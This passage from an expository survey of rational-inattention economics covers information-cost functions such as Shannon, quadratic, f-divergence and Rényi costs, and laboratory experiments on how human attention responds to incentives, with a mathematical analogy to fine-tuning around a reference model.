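| 0.99 | 0.637 | 4.60 | 0.480 | 1.96 | 1.126 | 27.0 |
| 0.999 | 0.685 | 6.91 | 0.498 | 2.00 | 1.723 | 253 |
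| 1 | 0.693 | ∞ | 0.500 | 2 | ∞ | ∞ |

Under Shannon's cost, certainty costs only 0.693κ, but the marginal cost of accuracy grows without limit as certainty approaches, so no finite reward makes the person learn the state for certain. Under the quadratic cost, the marginal cost rises only to 2κ, so anyone who earns at least 2κ for a correct answer learns the state for certain. The threshold is the same as under a chi-squared penalty around equal reference probabilities, because the two costs coincide in this symmetric problem. Under the log-likelihood-ratio cost, certainty has an infinite cost, and the error rate falls roughly in inverse proportion to the reward. At a reward of 20κ, the error rate is still 1.4 percent, compared with two in a billion under Shannon's cost.

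For other Tsallis costs, the total and marginal costs of certainty are both finite when σ is above 1. Only the total is finite when σ is between 0 and 1, and neither is when σ is below 0. The right pattern depends on the kind of information. A traveller can learn a departure time for certain by reading a timetable, while a firm that estimates demand from a sample of customers will never be completely sure of it.

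Pomatto and colleagues had the sampling case in mind. They assume that marginal cost is constant in two senses. Running two independent experiments costs the sum of their separate costs, and an experiment that works with probability one half, and otherwise reveals nothing, costs half as much as one that always works. Together with a continuity condition and the requirement that equally informative experiments cost the same, these assumptions imply the formula above. Calling 100 customers then costs ten times as much as calling 10. Under Shannon's cost, a test that is right 75 percent of the time costs 0.131κ, a second independent test adds only 0.099κ, and even a million tests cost less than 0.694κ in total. Bordoli and Iijima (2025), in *Convex Cost of Information via Statistical Divergence*, characterize convex information costs with a sub-additivity condition.

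### What posterior separability implies about choices

The convenience of posterior separability is little evidence that people behave as though they faced such a cost. Denti (2022), in *Posterior Separable Cost of Information*, gave conditions that economists can check against choices.

Suppose we observe someone in several decision problems and work out the posterior behind each action. We could then move posteriors between problems while keeping each problem's average posterior and the total use of each posterior the same. Each posterior contributes separately to the cost, so the total cost wouldn't change. If such a move would raise the person's total payoff, the original choices can't have been optimal. Denti's main condition is that no such move raises the total payoff, and a second condition is that each action is the best one at the posterior behind it. In an online appendix, Denti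 shows that an analyst can check the main condition with a linear program, and that extending the condition to moves between problems with different priors characterizes the uniform class.

The main condition is that a person can't gain by exchanging single posteriors between problems that share a prior. Ordinary rationality, under any information cost, rules out only gains from exchanging whole experiments. The main condition is stronger because it assumes that each posterior adds the same amount to the information cost, whatever other posteriors accompany it.

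de Oliveira and Mensch (2026), in *Posterior-Separable Costs and Menu Preferences*, work from a different kind of evidence, a person's preferences among menus of options before any learning takes place. One of their two axioms concerns useless options. If adding one set of options to a menu brings no benefit, and adding another set brings none either, then adding both sets together should bring none. The other axiom says that every menu has an "ignorance equivalent". This is a single option, requiring no information, that the person values as much as the menu and that adds nothing to the menu's value. Its payoffs in each state come from the straight line that touches the net payoff curves. They prove that an inattentive person satisfies both axioms exactly when the cost is posterior-separable and T meets a mild smoothness condition.

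Their example shows that when a cost has a kink, two options can bring a gain together even if neither does alone, which smoothness rules out. Two states are equally likely, and moving the probability of state one from ½ to p costs |p − ½| + (p − ½)². A safe option always pays 0. Option a pays 1.19 in state one and −1.31 in state two, and option b pays the reverse. Adding only a or only b to the safe option brings no gain. With both available, the person learns the state at a cost of 0.75 and earns 1.19, for a net gain of 0.44. Because of the kink, even the first small step of learning has a positive marginal cost, which is worth incurring only when both good and bad news would be useful.

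It is hard to call such a person irrational. A house buyer might well skip an inspection that could only confirm one choice, but pay for it once either result would lead to a good purchase. The axiom about useless options is therefore better read as a description of smooth costs than as a requirement of rationality.

### Learning in small steps

Another argument for the uniform class treats evidence gathering as a series of tiny steps. Suppose there are two states, and each step moves the probability of state one from p to p + ε or p − ε with equal chances. Let a step cost ½k(p)ε², where k(p) determines how costly it is to move beliefs at p. If T is a function whose second derivative is k, this cost is almost exactly the amount by which the step raises the average of T. Adding up the steps, the expected total cost is the average of T at the final beliefs minus T at the prior, whatever route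 the beliefs take.

Hébert and Woodford (2018), in *Information Costs and Sequential Information Sampling*, prove that, for any finite number of states, a model of gradual learning yields the same choice probabilities as a one-shot problem with a uniformly posterior-separable cost. In their model, the decision maker accumulates evidence continuously, chooses which states to learn about, faces a limit on how fast beliefs can move, and is penalized for delay.

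Morris and Strack studied the case of two states, in which a person watches a noisy signal at a constant cost per unit of time. The signal moves uncertain beliefs more than settled ones, adding variance at a rate proportional to p²(1 − p)², where p is the probability the person assigns to one of the states. The local cost per unit of variance is therefore proportional to 1/(p²(1 − p)²), and T is proportional to (2p − 1) log(p/(1 − p)). Economists call this the Wald cost, after the statistician Abraham Wald. At equal priors it matches the log-likelihood-ratio columns in the table.

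Shannon's cost has a local price of κ/(p(1 − p)), which rises more slowly near certainty. The same noisy signal would produce this cost only if the cost of watching per unit of time fell in proportion to p(1 − p) as the person became surer. At p = 0.99, watching would cost 4 percent of what it cost at p = ½. That might describe a reader who skims once the conclusion seems obvious, but not a laboratory that pays its staff by the hour.

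Bloedel and Zhong (2020), in *The Cost of Optimally Acquired Information*, consider every way of splitting an experiment into stages. A drug company, for instance, can run one large trial or several small ones, and can use early results to design later trials. If a cost already reflects the best plan, no two-stage plan should deliver the same information at a lower cost. They prove that, among sufficiently smooth costs, exactly the uniformly posterior-separable ones meet this condition.

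This is a strong argument for the class, but it applies to the cost after the learner has planned which experiments to run. The costs of individual experiments lead to a cost in this class only if learning in tiny steps costs no more than learning all at once, and every sequence of tiny steps to the same result costs the same. A trial with a large set-up cost violates the first condition.

### Dependence on the prior

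Under a uniformly posterior-separable cost, the same experiment can cost different amounts for people with different priors. For a test that is right 90 percent of the time in either state, Shannon's cost is 0.368κ for someone who considers the states equally likely and 0.017κ for someone who is already 99 percent sure of one. This difference makes sense if the cost represents the effort of taking in the result, since an expected result is easy to absorb, but not if it represents a laboratory's fee. The log-likelihood-ratio cost is the same at every prior, and so is the Wald cost for this symmetric test.

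*Experimental Cost of Information* (Denti, Marinacci and Rustichini, 2022) extends the objection by showing that if a cost falls as the prior gets closer to certainty, as Shannon's does, it cannot be derived from fixed costs for experiments, even when people can run experiments in sequence. The derivations from gradual sampling avoid this result because they let the cost of each small step depend on current beliefs.

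Ravid's bargaining game shows the practical consequences. A seller makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer for a good worth v, and a buyer incurs a cost to understand the offer, which might be a long contract. Suppose the buyer expects a price t with certainty. Under Shannon's cost, a buyer who is already certain has no uncertainty to reduce, so every experiment is free. The buyer can check the offer at no cost and reject anything other than t. The seller then does best by offering t, which confirms the buyer's expectation. Any price up to v can therefore be an equilibrium. Ravid removed most of these equilibria by requiring the buyer's strategy to remain optimal when the seller makes small random mistakes. Denti and colleagues show that no such refinement is needed if the cost depends only on the experiment. They also propose repairing any existing cost by computing it for each experiment at one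 fixed prior and applying the result to everyone.

Bloedel and Zhong reply that some dependence on the prior is unavoidable when people can learn in stages. The prior determines which early results are likely, and therefore the average cost of a flexible plan. They prove that, under regularity conditions, no cost that is independent of the prior passes their two-stage test. Denti and colleagues also accept that sequential learning makes costs depend on the prior, so the dispute is about which kinds of dependence are reasonable. The kind of dependence hardly matters for a single decision maker with a fixed prior, but it can completely change the prediction in a game, where one player's prior depends on what another player does.

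Denti points out a further odd implication of uniform separability. If someone finds it worthwhile to learn the state completely when the prior is moderate, then with slightly higher stakes the same person must also learn it completely when the prior is 0.999. In practice, most people who are 99.9 percent sure don't check. The implication holds for the quadratic cost because full information at prior π costs 2π(1 − π)κ, which vanishes as π approaches 1 about as fast as the gain from checking does.

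### Merging states that make no difference

Caplin and colleagues prove that Shannon's cost is the only uniformly posterior-separable cost that is invariant under compression. This property means that merging two states doesn't change a person's behavior if each action has the same payoff in both. For example, someone deciding whether to cancel an all-day picnic should behave the same way if we merge "rain in the morning" and "rain in the afternoon" into a single state, "rain".

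The quadratic cost of the same information depends on how finely the states are divided. If rain and dry weather are equally likely, learning which it will be costs 0.5κ. Splitting rain into two equally likely kinds lowers that cost to 0.375κ, even though the person learns nothing about the kind of rain. Shannon's cost is 0.693κ in both cases. Tsallis costs with an index below 1 have the opposite fault, since splitting a state raises the cost of learning about it.

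Invariance under compression is attractive when the cost is one of processing information that is already available. Bloedel and Zhong recommend Shannon's cost for that purpose. For producing new information, they recommend a cost they call Total Information,

Σ μ(i) b_ij D_KL(P_i‖P_j),

again summed over ordered pairs of states. It differs from the log-likelihood-ratio cost only in that the prior probability of state i multiplies a fixed coefficient b_ij. This change puts it in the uniform class, and it still makes two independent experiments cost the sum of their separate costs at a given prior. Pomatto and colleagues draw the same line with the example of a newspaper, which costs the publisher something to produce and the reader something else to absorb.

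Invariance under compression has a price, however. If merging states never matters, then neither does how similar they are.

### The threshold task

In a dot-motion experiment, a subject watches dots drift across a screen and earns a reward for correctly saying whether most of them move left or right. The state x is the direction and strength of the motion, from −1 when all the dots move left to 1 when they all move right. The payoffs depend only on whether x is positive or negative, so under Shannon's cost all the states on one side of zero are equivalent. The subject answers "right" with one probability, say 0.78, for every positive x and another, say 0.22, for every negative x. The probability therefore jumps at zero, and the subject is as accurate when the motion is almost imperceptible as when every dot moves the same way.

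Human response probabilities in such tasks instead rise smoothly along an S-shaped curve, as Hébert and Woodford (2020) note in *Neighborhood-Based Information Costs*. If the states are equally likely, switching to a quadratic cost, or to any other cost that treats all states symmetrically, doesn't remove the jump. The cost has to depend on which states resemble each other.

Hébert and Woodford do this by grouping similar states into neighbourhoods, which may overlap. Distinguishing between two states in a common neighbourhood carries an extra cost, while states that share no neighbourhood are costly to distinguish only from their own neighbours. With Shannon's entropy inside each neighbourhood, the cost is

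κ Σ c_i μ(X_i) I_i,

where μ(X_i) is the prior probability of neighbourhood X_i, c_i is its weight, and I_i is the mutual information between the signal and the state once we know that the state lies in X_i. A single neighbourhood containing every state gives Shannon's cost again.

An example with four equally likely states in a row shows the effect. "Right" is the correct answer in states 3 and 4, and each pair of adjacent states forms a neighbourhood with weight 1. If a correct answer is worth half of κ, the probabilities of answering "right" in the four states are 0.14, 0.29, 0.71 and 0.86. A Shannon cost scaled to give the same average accuracy produces 0.22, 0.22, 0.78 and 0.78. The neighbourhood cost penalises a large difference between the probabilities in states 2 and 3, so the subject spreads the change over all four states.

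As the states become a continuum, the cost approaches

(κ/4) ∫ μ(x) Σ p′(a|x)²/p(a|x) dx,

where p′(a|x) is the slope of the response probability and the sum runs over actions. The sum is the Fisher information, a standard statistical measure of how well a signal distinguishes x from nearby values. Squaring the slope is what rules out a jump. If the response probability rises by a fixed amount over an interval of width δ, its slope is proportional to 1/δ, and the cost of the rise is also proportional to 1/δ. A sudden jump would therefore cost an infinite amount. Hébert and Woodford prove that the best response to a threshold payoff is flat at the extremes and increasing in between, and curves upwards at the low end and downwards at the high end.

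The log-likelihood-ratio cost captures the similarity of states i and j through its coefficients β_ij. For states that lie on a scale, such as prices or temperatures, Pomatto and colleagues assume that the difficulty of telling two states apart depends only on the distance between them, and that a measurement with a standard normal error costs the same whatever states are possible. These assumptions make β_ij proportional to 1/(i − j)². Producing a given difference in behaviour between two states therefore costs 100 times as much when they are ten times as close. Unlike the neighbourhood cost, this cost gives every pair of states a positive coefficient, though the coefficient is small for distant pairs.

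Nested Shannon entropy is simpler and suits states that fall into natural groups, such as species within genera. It uses one price for learning the group and another for learning the state within the group:

κ_g I(signal; group) + κ_w I(signal; state | group).

Here I(signal; group) is the mutual information between the signal and the group, and the other term is the average mutual information between the signal and the state once the group is known. If κ_w equals κ_g, the sum is Shannon's cost. If members of a group look alike, κ_w should be higher than κ_g. Suppose that in the four-state task only states 2 and 3 look alike, and κ_w is twice κ_g. For a reward w, accuracy is 1/(1 + exp(−w/κ_g)) in the two distinctive states and 1/(1 + exp(−w/κ_w)) in the two similar ones. If w is 2κ_g, the subject answers "right" with probabilities 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88 in states 1 to 4. With many states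 and fixed groups, behaviour changes in steps at the borders between groups, so this cost suits categories better than continuous scales.

The jump also matters outside the laboratory. In a speculative attack on a currency, let x measure the weakness of its peg, and suppose the peg breaks if at least a fraction 1 − x of traders attack. Under Shannon's cost, if traders expect the peg to break above some threshold, each learns only whether x is above it. Suppose they attack with probability 0.78 above the threshold and 0.22 below it. Then any threshold between 0.22 and 0.78 is self-fulfilling, because enough traders attack just above it and too few just below. As the cost of information falls toward zero, almost any threshold between 0 and 1 becomes self-fulfilling, and the model no longer predicts when the attack will come. Under the Fisher-information cost, the probability of attacking changes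 continuously, so it must equal 1 − x at the threshold. Hébert and Woodford, building on work by Morris and Yang, explain that only one threshold satisfies this under mild conditions.

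## Information costs built from f-divergences

A posterior-separable cost depends on the beliefs that an experiment produces, but a cost can also depend directly on the experiment's signal distributions. An experiment is informative when its signals have different probabilities in different states, so a measure of how much the distributions differ across states can serve as its cost. Bloedel and colleagues build such a cost from f-divergences and call it f-information. Its simplest version splits the attention problem into one problem per state, each with the same form as the fine-tuning problem.

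### Distance from a common reference

Write p(s|θ) for the probability of signal s in state θ, and μ(θ) for the prior. The simplest kind of f-information is

min over q of Σ μ(θ) D_f( p(·|θ) ‖ q ),

the smallest average divergence between the signal distributions and a single reference q. The q that attains the minimum is the f-mean. Bloedel and colleagues call this version Csiszár information, after the mathematician Imre Csiszár, who studied it in 1972. In the general version, f takes the whole list of likelihood ratios for a signal, one for each state, and need not be a sum over states.

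The cost is minimized over references because a fixed reference would assign a positive cost to experiments that reveal nothing. Suppose the reference gives red and green signals probability ½ each. An experiment that shows red 90 percent of the time in every state reveals nothing about the state, but its KL divergence from this reference is 0.368. Minimizing over references selects 90 percent red and 10 percent green, which reduces the cost to zero. The minimum also ensures that discarding or blurring a signal never raises the cost. Fine-tuning has no such minimum because its penalty is meant to apply to any departure from the reference model, including one that is the same for every prompt.

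The f-mean and f-information are related as a mean and a variance are. The mean of a list of numbers is the point with the smallest total squared distance from them, and the variance is their average squared distance from the mean. For KL, the f-mean is the average signal distribution, and f-information is mutual information. For other divergences, the f-mean usually differs from the average signal distribution.

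The general class also includes posterior-separable costs. To get one, let f be infinite unless a signal's likelihood ratios average to 1 under the prior. The reference distribution must then equal the average signal distribution, and f can assign costs to posteriors using any convex function.

### The same problem as fine-tuning

As before, the person needs only one signal per action, so p(a|θ) is the probability of action a in state θ. Minimizing the cost over q is the same as letting the person pick q to maximize the net payoff,

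Σ μ(θ) [ Σ p(a|θ) u(a,θ) − κ D_f( p(·|θ) ‖ q ) ].

Once q is fixed, nothing connects the states. In each one, the person maximizes average payoff minus κ times the f-divergence from q. This is exactly the fine-tuning problem, with the state as the prompt and the f-mean as the reference model. The choice rule derived earlier therefore holds in every state,

p(a|θ) = q(a) · (f∗)′( (u(a,θ) − λ(θ))/κ ),

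where λ(θ) makes the probabilities in state θ add to one.

This gives a solution in two steps. The person's best net payoff for a given q is the prior-average of

λ(θ) + κ Σ q(a) f∗( (u(a,θ) − λ(θ))/κ ),

with each λ(θ) set to minimize it. The first step is to find the q that maximizes this average, and the second is to put q and the multipliers into the choice rule. To check a candidate q, compute the prior-average of f∗((u(a,θ) − λ(θ))/κ) for each action. It must be the same for every action with positive weight in q, and no higher for any other action. Under KL this becomes the test given earlier for whether an inattentive person ever takes the bus.

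Bloedel and colleagues prove the two-step result for general f-information, provided that the marginal penalty grows without limit and f meets some regularity conditions. In the general case, f∗ takes a list of payoffs, one for each state. The probability of an action in one state can then depend on the action's payoffs in other states, so the match with fine-tuning is no longer exact.

### A chi-squared example

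Under mutual information, one can rarely write the f-mean as a formula. Bloedel and colleagues show that a chi-squared penalty makes it much easier to find if the price κ exceeds the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in the problem. No action in the f-mean then drops out in any state, and the choice probabilities are linear in payoffs:

p(a|θ) = q(a) [ 1 + (u(a,θ) − ū(θ))/κ ],

where ū(θ) is the average payoff in state θ under q. The f-mean maximizes

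Σ q(a) m(a) + (1/(4κ)) Σ q(a) q(b) D(a,b),

where m(a) is the prior-average payoff of action a, and D(a,b) is the prior-average of the squared difference between the payoffs of a and b. This is a quadratic program, so for any given set of actions in use, the weights solve a system of linear equations. The second term rewards variety, because information is worth more when the actions differ more in what they pay. A higher price shrinks that term.

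Suppose a person can guess which of two equally likely states holds, earning 1 if right and 0 if wrong, or take a safe payoff of 0.6. Let κ be 1.25, which exceeds the payoff range of 1. The average payoffs are 0.5 for each guess and 0.6 for the safe option. D is 1 between the two guesses and 0.26 between a guess and the safe option. The quadratic program gives each guess a weight of 0.25 and the safe option a weight of 0.5, so ū is 0.55 in both states. The person guesses right with probability 0.25 × (1 + 0.45/1.25) = 0.34, guesses wrong with probability 0.14, and takes the safe option with probability 0.52. This last probability is slightly above the safe option's weight, so the f-mean differs from average behaviour.

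The gain is tiny. The person nets 0.601, compared with 0.600 from always taking the safe option and 0.600 from always guessing. Small changes in the safe payoff therefore have large effects:

| Safe payoff | Weight of the safe option in the f-mean | Probability of the safe option | Same probability with the reference fixed at ¼, ¼, ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0 | 0 | 0.518 |
| 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.520 | 0.520 |
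| 0.61 | 1 | 1 | 0.522 |

At a payoff of 0.60, an observer couldn't tell the attentive person from a model fine-tuned around a fixed reference. If the payoff changes by 0.01 in either direction, the difference becomes obvious, because only the person's reference moves.

When the actions' payoffs are uncorrelated across states, Bloedel and colleagues reduce the search for the f-mean to finding two numbers. For example, three independent gambles might pay 1 or 0, 0.8 or 0.2, and 0.6 or 0.4, with both outcomes of each gamble equally likely. All three have an average payoff of 0.5, but their f-mean weights are 0.48, 0.45 and 0.07. As long as the price is above 1, it doesn't affect these weights, only how strongly the person responds to the gambles' actual payoffs.

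The condition on the price also limits how much the example can show, because it keeps every likelihood ratio below 2 under chi-squared and would keep them below e under KL. In this range the two penalties give similar results. With κ = 1.25, an agent with Shannon's cost would switch from guessing to the safe option at a payoff of 0.597, which is within the narrow range (0.596 to 0.604) where the chi-squared agent mixes.

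### Dominated and salient actions

A person who chooses the reference q never gives weight to a strictly dominated action, one that pays less than some other action in every state. Moving that action's reference weight and choice probabilities to the better action would raise the payoff in every state without raising the divergence. If the example above included a second, worse safe option that paid 0.5, the person would choose it with probability zero. If the reference were instead fixed at ¼ for each of the four options, the person would still choose the worse safe option with probability 0.245.

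Bloedel and colleagues interpret an action's weight in the f-mean as its salience. They call action *a* more salient than action *b* if the person chooses *a* at least as often as *b* in every state where the two have the same payoff. If there is at least one such state, and if f has an infinite slope at zero, *a* is more salient exactly when its weight in the f-mean is at least as large. Other economists have used the same choice rule with weights that the analyst supplies, to represent a default or an eye-catching product. Supplied weights suit attention that people cannot control. When the weights come from the f-mean, salience depends on the whole menu and on the stakes, and a useless option cannot have any salience.

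### How many actions people use

In the guessing example, the person uses three actions although there are only two states. Under a posterior-separable cost, a person never needs more actions than there are states, so using three could never be the only optimal behaviour. Bloedel and colleagues prove that, under f-information, a person never needs more than the number of states plus one.

Both limits come from counting equations. If the multipliers are fixed, each action keeps its likelihood ratios and only the weights in q can vary. With n states, the weights must satisfy n + 1 linear equations, because the probabilities must add to one in each state and the weights themselves must add to one. If the person uses more than n + 1 actions, the weights can shift without violating these equations or changing the payoff until one action's weight reaches zero. Under a posterior-separable cost,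 the equation for the total weight follows from the others, which lowers the limit to n.

The extra action distinguishes Csiszár costs from posterior-separable ones. Bloedel and colleagues show that with three or more states, a smooth Csiszár cost matches the predictions of a posterior-separable cost in every decision problem only if it is proportional to mutual information. They prove this by examining how fast the logarithm of an action's likelihood ratio rises with its payoff. If this rate is constant, f∗ is an exponential and the cost is mutual information. If the rate varies anywhere, they construct a problem with n states in which the only optimal behaviour uses n + 1 actions.

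"Smooth" here requires the slope of f to be minus infinity at zero, which rules out chi-squared and every other member of the power family with an exponent above 1. The slope must also grow without limit, which rules out the members with an exponent below 1. The theorem covers the mixed chi-squared penalty. For pure chi-squared, the guessing example still shows that the predictions differ.

### Alpha-divergence costs

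Ui works out Csiszár information for the whole power family, including the members the general theorem does not cover. His index α can be any real number and equals 1 minus twice the exponent in the earlier table, so α = −3 gives chi-squared and α = −1 gives KL. Above α = −1, the marginal penalty for making an action more likely levels off.

In all these cases, the f-mean is a generalized mean of each action's probabilities across states, weighted by the prior and then rescaled so that the results add to one across actions. The mean is arithmetic for KL, a root mean square for chi-squared, geometric at α = 1 and harmonic at α = 3. In the guessing example, each guess has probability 0.34 in one state and 0.14 in the other, with a root mean square of 0.26. The safe option has probability 0.52 in both states, so its root mean square is also 0.52. Dividing by the total, 1.04, gives back the weights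 ¼, ¼ and ½.

How the set of actions in use varies from state to state depends on α:

- Below −1, each state has a payoff cutoff. The person uses the actions in the f-mean that pay more than the cutoff and no others.
- From −1 up to but not including 1, the person uses the same actions in every state.
- From 1 upwards, the f-mean contains only the actions that the person uses in every state. Any other action appears only in states where it has the highest payoff of all, and only if that payoff is high enough.

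The change at α = 1 comes from the generalized mean. When α is below 1, an action used in any one state has a positive mean, so it belongs to the f-mean. Unless α is below −1, the penalty for abandoning an action in the f-mean is steep enough to keep it in use in every state. A geometric or harmonic mean is zero if any of the probabilities is zero, so when α is at least 1, an action can be used in some states and still have no weight.

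Ui illustrates the patterns with three equally likely states and a price of 1. Action a yields 2, 1 and −7 in states 1 to 3, action b yields 1, 2 and −8, and action c always yields 0. The table gives the probabilities of a, b and c, in that order, as percentages.

| α | Divergence | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | Chi-squared | 62.0, 32.8, 5.2 | 32.8, 62.0, 5.2 | 0, 0, 100 |
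| −1 | KL penalty | 64.1, 23.5, 12.3 | 23.6, 64.1, 12.3 | 0.1, 0.0, 99.9 |
| 0 | Squared Hellinger | 63.9, 18.7, 17.4 | 21.1, 61.2, 17.7 | 1.6, 1.1, 97.3 |
| 1 | KL in the opposite direction | 61.3, 12.5, 26.2 | 16.6, 56.6, 26.8 | 2.8, 2.0, 95.2 |
| 3 | Power family, exponent −1 | 50, 0, 50 | 0, 50, 50 | 0, 0, 100 |

The 0.0 under KL is a small positive number, while the plain zeros are exact. Under chi-squared, the person avoids both bad actions completely in state 3. As α rises from −1 to 1, the information cost of avoiding them increases. At α = 1 the person still takes them almost 5 percent of the time, which lowers the average payoff in that state by about 0.36. At α = 3 the person instead leaves a and b out of the f-mean and takes each only where it is the best action. In state 1, as in the earlier example, an action that pays 1 gets no probability while one that pays 0 gets half, but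 here the person has chosen the reference.

A posterior-separable cost based on the same powers cannot produce the last row. Its choice rule contains the same function, but Ui shows that when the exponent is negative, any action the person ever takes must have positive probability in every state. Otherwise a signal would rule out a state, and the cost would be infinite.

### Costs based on Rényi divergence

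The Rényi divergence of order r,

log( Σ p(a)^r q(a)^(1−r) ) / (r − 1),

puts a logarithm around the sum that defines the power family. Csaba (2021), in *Attention Elasticities and Invariant Information Costs*, uses it to define a cost called alpha-mutual information, again by minimizing over a common reference. It has the same f-mean as Ui's cost with exponent r, because both costs depend on an experiment only through Z, the total of the generalized means before rescaling. Ui's cost is (Z^r − 1)/(r(r − 1)), and Csaba's is (r/(r − 1)) log Z. They rank experiments identically, so behaviour that is optimal under Csaba's cost is also optimal under Ui's at some other price.

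Csaba also shows that an increasing function of this cost is posterior-separable, and that function is Z up to a constant factor. This explains why the person in the guessing example mixes three actions. The chi-squared cost is κ(Z² − 1)/2, so the marginal cost of Z is κZ, which rises as the person learns more. At a safe payoff of 0.6, the marginal cost is 1.25 for someone who always plays safe and 1.35 for someone who always guesses. Guessing is worthwhile at 1.25 but not at 1.35, so the person guesses just often enough to bring the marginal cost to 1.30, where guessing and playing safe are equally good. Under a posterior-separable cost, the marginal cost would be constant, and the person would either always guess or always play safe, except in an exact tie.

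Shannon's cost is the only uniformly posterior-separable cost that is invariant under compression, but many costs outside that class also have this property. Csaba proves that alpha-mutual information has it for every positive order. Csiszár information has it too. Both costs therefore still predict the unrealistic jump in the dot-motion task, but Bloedel and colleagues show how to add nests of similar states to any f-information cost.

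Bordoli and Iijima derive Rényi divergences from assumptions about costs. They assume that a random mixture of two experiments costs no more than the average of their costs, and that running two different experiments together costs no more than running them separately. Ten independent copies of one experiment must still cost ten times as much as one copy, and a more informative experiment can't cost less. They prove that a cost satisfies these conditions exactly when it is the highest of several weighted combinations of Rényi and KL divergences between the experiment's signal distributions.

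The simplest new member of the class is a positive multiple of

−log Σ_s Π p(s|θ)^w(θ),

where the weights w(θ) are non-negative, add to one and do not all fall on one state. If the weights equal the prior, this is Ui's cost at α = 1, so KL in the opposite direction links the two approaches. More generally, Bloedel and colleagues know of no simple relation between f-information and Rényi-based costs.

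Bordoli and Iijima apply this cost to the same kind of problem as the guessing example. With equal weights on the two states and a large enough reward for a correct guess, the person uses all three actions over a range of safe payoffs. Under any posterior-separable cost, this can happen for at most one reward at each safe payoff. In two experiments of this form by Mark Dean and Nathaniel Neligh, 64 and 69 percent of subjects used all three actions. Those shares are far too high to be explained by exact ties, but subjects made the choice repeatedly, and some may have used all three actions because they changed strategy or made mistakes.

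### Additive perturbed utility

Randomness in choice need not come from limited information. In additive perturbed utility, a model by Drew Fudenberg, Ryota Iijima and Tomasz Strzalecki, people know what each action pays but choose probabilities to maximize

Σ [ p(a) u(a) − c(p(a)) ],

where the convex function c rewards spreading probability over several actions. One can think of c as the effort of making sure to pick the right action. If c(p) = κp log p, the result is the ordinary logit rule.

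Bloedel and colleagues show that this model and Csiszár information make the same predictions when the actions are interchangeable beforehand, meaning that swapping their payoffs never changes how likely a state is. The f-mean is then uniform, and with n actions the two models match when c(p) = κf(np)/n. Every suitably normalized c corresponds to some f. Data from symmetric problems therefore can't show whether people choose at random because they don't know the payoffs or because precise choice takes effort.

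Asymmetric problems can separate the two explanations. Suppose a traveller chooses between a bus and a train that are interchangeable beforehand, and consider a state in which both give the same utility. Both models assign each a probability of ½. Now suppose half the buses are painted red and the rest blue, so that the traveller has three options. Additive perturbed utility gives each option a probability of ⅓, so the train's probability falls. With Csiszár information, the train's probability stays at ½ because the two kinds of bus share the old bus's weight in the f-mean.

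## What experiments on human attention show

Economists can test information costs in the laboratory, where they know the true state and can see what people choose. In the standard task, a subject looks at a display, such as 100 red and blue balls, and earns a reward for correctly saying which of several possible states it is in. The experimenter repeats the task many times and varies the reward, the prior, the available actions or the similarity of the states. The reward is usually points, each of which adds one percentage point to the chance of winning a cash prize, so payoffs are proportional to points even for people who dislike risk.

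### The response curve

A response curve plots accuracy against the reward. Bloedel and colleagues derive it for Csiszár information. Suppose that all states are equally likely and that in each state a share γ of the actions pays w, while the rest pay nothing. Guessing which of five states holds has γ = 0.2, and naming one of the five that does not hold has γ = 0.8. The problem is symmetric, so the f-mean gives every action the same weight. If ρ is the probability of earning the reward, the likelihood ratio is ρ/γ for right actions and (1 − ρ)/(1 − γ) for wrong ones, and the person raises ρ until

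f′(ρ/γ) − f′((1 − ρ)/(1 − γ)) = w/κ.

Under Shannon's cost the solution is a logistic curve,

ρ = γ exp(w/κ) / (γ exp(w/κ) + 1 − γ).

With two states, this curve is steepest at the start and flattens as accuracy approaches 100 percent. With more than two, it is S-shaped and gets steeper until accuracy reaches 50 percent, which happens at w = 1.4κ for five states.

The curve of accuracy against reward has a different shape under other generators f. Bloedel and colleagues prove that the curve is concave at every γ exactly when f″ falls until t = 1 and rises after it. Concavity means that each extra unit of reward adds less accuracy than the one before. Under this condition, moving a likelihood ratio further from 1 in either direction adds steadily more to the information cost. One cost that meets the condition is the sum of KL in the opposite direction and twice the power-family member with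 exponent 3. The curve is S-shaped if the ratio of the third derivative of f∗ to the second never increases. Under Shannon's cost that ratio is constant.

### Attention responds to incentives

*Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2023) reports the broadest set of experiments. An earlier version (Dean and Neligh, 2018) describes four experiments in detail. All four use the display of 100 balls with no time limit, so anyone willing to count could get every answer right.

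Dean and Neligh tested whether people choose how much to learn by showing 28 subjects a display with either 49 or 51 red balls, each equally likely. Subjects could take a safe 50 points or an option that paid slightly more with 51 red balls and less with 49, so they had little reason to look closely. The researchers then added a third option, which paid 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51. This made it worthwhile to find out the number, and subjects who found 51 had good reason to take the second option. When the display had 51 red balls, subjects chose that option 56 percent of the time, up from 28 percent. If people's information had been fixed, or their choices had varied only because their tastes fluctuated, a new option could not have made an old one more popular.

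In another experiment, 52 subjects guessed whether there were 49 or 51 red balls, 50 times at each of four reward levels. They were right 67 percent of the time for 5 points, 71 percent for 40, 72 percent for 70 and 75 percent for 95. Any model of costly attention predicts that people use the information they have sensibly and that their accuracy never falls as the reward rises. For 81 percent of subjects, the data showed no significant violation of either prediction.

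*Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2026) used these and other data to test the rival theory that people have a fixed capacity for attention. If they do, rewards can redirect attention but not increase it, so accuracy in these tasks should be the same at every reward. The ball data contradict this prediction (p < 0.01), and so do data from an online experiment that Caplin, Csaba, Leahy and Nov published in 2020. In that experiment, 814 people looked at 24 polygons and judged whether more of them had seven sides or nine. Accuracy was 63 percent for 1 point, 66 percent for 2, 4 or 8 points, 69 percent for 16 and 68 percent for 32. Accuracy responded least to rewards in the versions where the two counts were closest.

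Dewan and Neligh (2020) gave 81 subjects two tasks, with rewards from 1 to 100 points. In one they counted between 38 and 42 dots, and in the other they judged whether an angle measured 35, 40, 45, 50 or 55 degrees. Caplin, Martin and colleagues find a strong response to rewards in the dot task. If subjects had attended as closely in the lowest quarter of rewards as in the highest, their payoff in the lowest quarter would have risen by about 24 percent of the maximum. In the angle task they find no reliable response (p = 0.54). People can recount dots, but looking at an angle for longer doesn't help much. A fixed capacity may therefore describe some kinds of perception well, and tasks that rely on those kinds of perception can't reveal the shape of an information cost.

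### The response is weaker than Shannon's cost predicts

Shannon's cost has only one free number, κ, so accuracy at one reward determines accuracy at every other. The next table shows the accuracy that each of several costs predicts at the other rewards when κ is set to match the 67 percent that subjects achieved for 5 points in the ball task. The values of α follow Ui's numbering.

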